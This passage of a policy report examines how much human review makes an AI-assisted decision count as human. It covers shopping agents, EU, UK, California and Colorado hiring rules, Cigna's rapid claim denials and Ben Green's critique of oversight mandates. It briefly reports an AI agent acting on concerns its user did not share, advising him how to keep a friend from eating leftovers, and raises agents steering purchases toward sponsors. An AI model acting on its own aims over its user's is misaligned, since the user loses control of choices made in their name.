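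An agent may also be more competent than its user. When Greubel and colleagues' chatbot promoted the better fund, it helped many people avoid the worse one, and Shaw and Nave's participants gained from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. There is also a case for delegation even without better results, because people are entitled to decide which decisions deserve their attention. Someone who doesn't care which brand of rice arrives loses nothing by letting an agent choose, and insisting on approval would override their choice to delegate.

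This argument is strongest when people know what they are delegating, which is difficult when they can't see all the options. A user who lets an agent choose the rice has not knowingly agreed to let a sponsor choose it. Redman's agent also acted on concerns that Redman did not share. When a friend came to stay, it advised Redman on how to keep the friend from eating the leftovers. That mistake was harmless and easy to notice, but if an agent misjudged its user in the same way when comparing pensions, the mistake might go undetected for years.

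People can also lose skills by delegating, as may have happened to doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. Sharma and colleagues argue that people can lose a skill without losing control. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with GPS. The loss matters more when people need the skill to judge the agent. For example, someone who no longer knows what flights usually cost cannot tell that all three flights the agent lists are expensive.

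Dependence also makes the agent hard to give up. Sharma and colleagues found severe dependence in more than one in 10,000 conversations, with users saying things like "I can't get through my day without you". More dependent users also had more conversations in which they risked forming false beliefs or acting in ways that did not fit their values. It is unclear whether dependence causes this, since people in distress may both rely on a chatbot more and judge its advice less well.

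There is little evidence yet on how shopping agents affect any of this. The delivery companies DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents, according to Financial Express. Until there is more evidence, users can protect themselves much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators, by doing the task themselves now and then. Someone who finds and books every fifth flight without the agent will learn what it leaves out and will still know how to do the task.

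## What the law counts as a human decision

Job applicants usually have no say in whether an employer uses AI, unlike people who choose to let an agent shop for them. Several laws therefore give applicants extra rights when a machine makes or helps make the hiring decision. Each law needs a test for how much a human contributed to the decision.

Suppose software gives an applicant for a warehouse manager job a score of 42 out of 100. A recruiter with formal authority to hire the applicant sees the score, interviews them for half an hour and rejects them. Whether the law treats the rejection as a human decision depends on where the applicant lives.

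### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble lists online recruiting without any human intervention as an example. An employer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the employer relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can demand that a person intervene and contest the result.

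The word "solely" seems to put the recruiter's decision outside Article 22. But in guidelines issued in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a company can't avoid the article through token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of Uber, which had dismissed drivers after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

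The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA scored how likely the applicant was to repay. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but kept secret how it weighted the information. It argued that only the lender made decisions. The court held that SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

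The court wanted to close a gap in protection. The lender could say that a person had made the decision, and it usually could not explain the score. The agency could explain the score but would say it had only supplied information. So an applicant would have had no effective way to challenge either of them.

If an outside company produced the warehouse applicant's score, the same reasoning could apply even though the recruiter interviewed the applicant. The German court that referred the SCHUFA case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Suppose the recruiter has interviewed 50 people with scores below 50 and rejected 49 of them. The recruiter may have relied strongly on the scores, but the 49 may also have interviewed badly. If recruiters who never see the scores reject about as many of the same applicants, the scores have little effect on the decisions. Few employers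 will have made that comparison, and the SCHUFA judgment sets no threshold for how strong the reliance must be.

The argument about a gap is weaker when the employer runs its own software, because the applicant can ask one organisation about both the score and the decision.

### A duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how companies build and use a system, whoever turns out to have made a given decision. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

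- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- stop the system

Another article requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When a system identifies someone from their face or other physical features, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

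The recruiter should therefore know what a score of 42 means and which kinds of applicant the software tends to misjudge. But the provision on automation bias requires only that people be able to remain aware of the bias. Awareness seems to be a weak remedy, since training in AI did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from ChatGPT's errors.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for recruitment software and most other stand-alone systems. Until then, Article 22 remains the main EU-wide rule on human involvement in a case like the recruiter's.

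### What the person must contribute in Britain and California

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, such as scoring an applicant. The Act also lets companies make most automated decisions without one of the EU's three justifications, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The test therefore mostly determines who receives these safeguards, and less often whether the decision was lawful.

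The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, explains the test for recruiters in *Meaningful human involvement*. A person is meaningfully involved if they have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. They are not meaningfully involved if they simply apply the system's outcome without considering whether it was appropriate. The warehouse recruiter passes this test if the result was still undecided when the interview began.

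These two descriptions don't cover everyone. A recruiter might have full authority to override the scores, think briefly about each one, and never override any. The first description is mostly about what a person could do, while the second is about what they did. Employers seem to judge themselves by the first. The ICO found that most regarded their recruitment tools as decision support, although the evidence suggested that some decisions were in practice fully automated.

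California's rules, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For a person to count as involved, they must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
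- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. A score of 42 could be an estimate of the applicant's chance of doing well in the job, a ranking against the other applicants, or a measure of how closely the CV matches the advertisement. A recruiter who reads it as a 42% chance of success when it measures the wording of the CV may fail the test even after a careful interview. None of the conditions concerns time, though, and a recruiter with 200 files and one afternoon cannot analyse much.

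If the recruiter meets all three conditions, California's rules on automated decisions do not apply. Otherwise, the employer must give notice, explain on request how the technology works, and offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Some hiring tools are exempt from this last duty if they only assess ability to do the job and do not discriminate unlawfully. The law firm Taft, in *Reminder* (2026), reads the rules as encouraging employers to keep a person critically "in the loop". The rules also give employers a reason to describe their current recruiters as "in the loop" without changing what those recruiters do.

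### Colorado's presumption that the score mattered

Whether Colorado's law applies depends on how the score affected the decision, so the recruiter's involvement does not automatically exempt the case. The state legislature passed SB 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, in May 2026 to replace a 2024 law that never took effect. The new Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers employment, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care and public services. Unlike California's rules, it has no exemption for small organisations.

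The Act applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026), the output must be "a non-de minimis factor" in the outcome, meaning more than trivial. The Act lists ranking, scoring and recommending among the ways an output can materially influence a decision. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner points out in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) that the Act has no general exception for decisions that a person reviews. It adds that a tool's output will be more than trivial in most situations, because otherwise there would be no reason to use the tool.

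An applicant can hardly prove that a score influenced a recruiter, because the recruiter and the employer hold all the evidence. The rules that Colorado's Department of Law adopted on 19 November 2026 therefore presume that an output influenced the decision if it is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process" (Rule 6.2). *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting consultant's account, quotes the adopted text. The recruiter saw the score of 42 before the interview, so the presumption applies.

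Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) says that, under the rules, an output may also materially influence a decision by filtering, organising or narrowing the information that people consider, or by making the decision without meaningful human involvement. An employer that uses scores to pick 20 of 300 applications for a recruiter to read may therefore come under the Act even if the recruiter never sees the scores.

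Rule 6.3 contains an example very close to the warehouse case. A hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption still applies, because the manager saw the score while deciding. But the manager can probably rebut it by providing evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot. According to Staney, the evidence that can help an employer includes the following:

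- the person deciding independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output
- they had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- they had the authority to conduct their own review
- they had expertise in the subject
- the employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output

This list comes closer to this report's definition of effective control than any of the other laws do. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips on what this means for employers: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

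This evidence can show that the recruiter did independent work, but the score may still have affected the outcome, which is what matters under the Act. A recruiter who has seen a score of 42 may spend the half-hour interview looking for weaknesses, and ask a candidate with a 91 easier questions. The notes would then document a thorough review that the score had shaped from the start. Recruiters could instead write down their own assessment before opening the score, as participants do in many experiments on advice. One option in the August draft of the rules would have expressly accepted this as evidence, but for the warehouse applicant, the recruiter would have to do it after the interview, with the score still hidden.

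The last item on the list has a different weakness, which is that an employer could produce the evidence deliberately. The warehouse employer lacks this evidence because the rejection was consistent with the applicant's score of 42. If the applicant had scored 91, the rejection would have counted as evidence, since the recruiter had evidently not copied the software in that case. But an employer that wanted a record of independence could encourage recruiters to depart from a few scores each month. As with the bail judges, the number of overrides would not show whether the recruiters had judged well.

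An earlier draft, from October, was easier on employers. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the presumption in that draft arose only when the decision matched the output. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) still objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* and urged the state to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard.

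The objection has some force, because the Act requires an effect on the outcome, and seeing a score does not prove that it had one. But a presumption only determines who must produce the evidence, and only the employer can produce it. The employer's purchase of the software is also some evidence against a claim that the score made no real difference.

The Act excludes tools used only to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A tool that gives a recruiter a summary of a CV, with no score, might fall outside the Act. But a summary that omits the applicant's six years running a warehouse could do as much damage as a low score, and the recruiter would have less reason to be suspicious.

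The table gives the likely results for the recruiter and for two less careful versions of the same process. No court has yet applied the California or Colorado test.

| What happened to the applicant who scored 42 | EU, Article 22 | Britain | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter who was ready to hire them held a half-hour interview | Human, unless the recruiter relied strongly on the score | Human | Human | Presumed influence, probably rebuttable |
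| A recruiter who never hires anyone below 50 held a five-minute interview | Probably automated | Probably automated | Probably automated | Presumed influence, hard to rebut |
| Software rejected everyone below 50 before a person looked | Automated | Automated | Automated | Covered |

### What a rejected applicant gains in Colorado

If the Act covers the decision, the employer owes the applicant information and a human review, but it has not necessarily done anything wrong. Under the deadlines Staney gives, an employer that rejects an applicant on 1 March 2027 has until 31 March to explain the decision and the part that the software played. If the applicant asks for a human review on 5 April, the employer must confirm the request by 15 April and finish the review by 20 May, by which time it may well have hired someone else to run the warehouse. AI "may not assist" in the review.

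The applicant can also correct factual errors in the data, such as a missing job, but Zweifel-Keegan notes that applicants cannot correct scores and predictions. The Act requires the reviewer to have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, according to Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026).

Employers have to provide this review only where it is "commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists relevant factors, including the potential harm to the person, the cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses must support its refusal with specific evidence. If an employer rejects 400 people and 40 ask for a review, half-hour reviews would take 20 hours in total. A large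 employer would struggle to show that this is unreasonable, but a charity with one part-time recruiter might succeed.

It is uncertain when anyone will enforce these duties. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original law, the US Justice Department filed its own complaint, and a federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026, according to the compliance company KPA. The state then replaced the law, but the case continues. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) says that xAI has until 28 days after the rules are adopted, which would be about 17 December, to ask the court to block the new Act. The state's attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Nobody else can enforce it, because it gives applicants no right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a business 60 days to correct a violation before seeking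 penalties.

The rules themselves were still awaiting a formal legal opinion and publication in early December, and become final 20 days after publication.

### An insurer's doctors and 1.2 seconds per claim

Arizona regulates the review directly in health insurance. Under House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, an insurer cannot deny a claim as medically unnecessary until its medical director, a doctor, has individually reviewed the denial. The doctor must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The same rules apply when an insurer refuses prior authorisation for treatment on medical grounds.

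*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a ProPublica investigation, documented what such a rule is meant to prevent. The insurer's PxDx system compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. If the claim did not match the list, the system set it aside for denial and a doctor signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took about ten seconds to deny 50 claims at a time.

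Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, that it helped doctors get paid faster, and that patients had already received the care in question. But patients could still be left with the bill, and nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The doctors had no effective control over the denials, although they had formal authority over each one. An outsider could not have learned this from the signed denials alone. ProPublica established it from internal records of the time spent and the number of claims.

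Reviewing claims in batches like this would clearly break a rule that requires individual review. It is less clear whether a doctor who opened each file for 20 seconds would break Arizona's law, which sets no minimum time. Spending five minutes on each of 300,000 claims would take 25,000 hours, which is almost 80 doctors working full-time for two months. To avoid that cost, an insurer might pay many of the smaller claims without review, so the rule could protect patients even if doctors caught no mistakes.

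### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules like these can make matters worse. Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that staff keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. All of them rely on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that people mostly can't. They defer to wrong advice and reject right advice, and explanations don't reliably help them tell the two apart.

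If that is true, an oversight rule protects no one. Green thinks it still reassures legislators, courts and the public, so agencies can go on using algorithms that would otherwise be hard to defend. When something goes wrong, the rule also lets the agency that bought the system and the company that built it blame the official who signed.

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge who had seen a risk score from a commercial system called COMPAS sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis objected that nobody could challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court let courts keep using such scores, provided that the scores are not the deciding factor and come with written warnings about their limits. The court relied partly on judges being free to disagree with a score, but a judge who does not know how the system works has little basis for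 deciding when to disagree.

Political commitments to human control face the same objection unless they specify what control requires. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham is worried mainly about AI that improves itself without human direction, which is a larger matter than recruitment. But a country could promise oversight, as the United States and China might for military decisions, and meet that promise with reviewers like Cigna's. The independent checks could do more than such a promise if they test whether the overseers catch errors.

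Green's factual premise is too broad, given later evidence. The Swedish radiologists rejected most of the AI's highest-risk flags, apparently with good reason, and the law students in the default-judgment experiment corrected most of their assistant's errors. The premise is much better supported when people cannot check a prediction, such as one about a defendant's future conduct, or when they must approve hundreds of items in a row.

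Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test. It assumes that governments would abandon flawed algorithms if there were no oversight rule. Some might instead use them without any human review, and in that case a rule that led reviewers to catch a tenth of the errors would be better than no rule. Loomis's case suggests that Green is right about at least some courts.

### Three replies

One response is to keep the human reviewer and improve the conditions of review. Colorado's list of evidence supports this approach, since it favours employers that give recruiters time, other information and real authority. But organisations often buy these systems to save that time. Staney observes that employers bought ranking tools so that recruiters could get through candidates faster, and that Colorado now treats the speed as evidence against them. If a proper review takes half an hour, the score may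 save no time for an employer that interviews everyone. The employer might then stop using the score, which is reasonable if the score was not improving its decisions.

Green prefers to make agencies show, before they use an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the decision at all and that research supports the kind of oversight they propose. The public could then review and reject the plan. Existing guidance tends to start after an organisation has decided to use an algorithm. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) expressly leaves aside whether an organisation should use one in a given process, although it warns that algorithms may be less suitable the more a decision depends on human insight, experience or intuition. It also says that human decisions are not always better or more transparent. An agency's proof should therefore cover the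 process without the algorithm too.

An employer could test its recruiters fairly cheaply by taking the original applications of 40 employees who turned out to be excellent, attaching a false score of 42 to each, and mixing them with ordinary files. Suppose recruiters who see the scores reject 30 of the 40, and a similar group who see no scores reject 12. The false scores then led to about 18 more rejections of good applicants, and the review did not catch the errors. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked in much the same way. The method has limits, because recruiters may take more care if they suspect a test, and the employer can't include good applicants it rejected in the past, since it never found out how good they were. The closest legal requirement is Article 14 of the AI Act, under which oversight must be effective, but developers do not have to measure how many errors people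 catch.

The remaining option is to hold the institution responsible for the result, no matter who signed the decision. Cigna's managers chose the system and the pace, so penalizing individual doctors would not have reached the people best able to change them. The SCHUFA ruling is a step in this direction because it applies to the company that produced the score, and Colorado's law places its duties on the employer instead of the recruiter. An institution that is held responsible for its errors also has a reason to check whether its reviewers help prevent them.

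The institution might find that they are not, and remove them. That may be the right decision for a task where the AI is better and errors are easy to reverse. But nobody would be there to limit the damage when the software breaks, which the child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania did. Liability also works only if somebody discovers the harm. Applicants who never learn that they were scored will not complain about the score, so holding institutions responsible still depends on the notices and explanations that Colorado and California are about to require.
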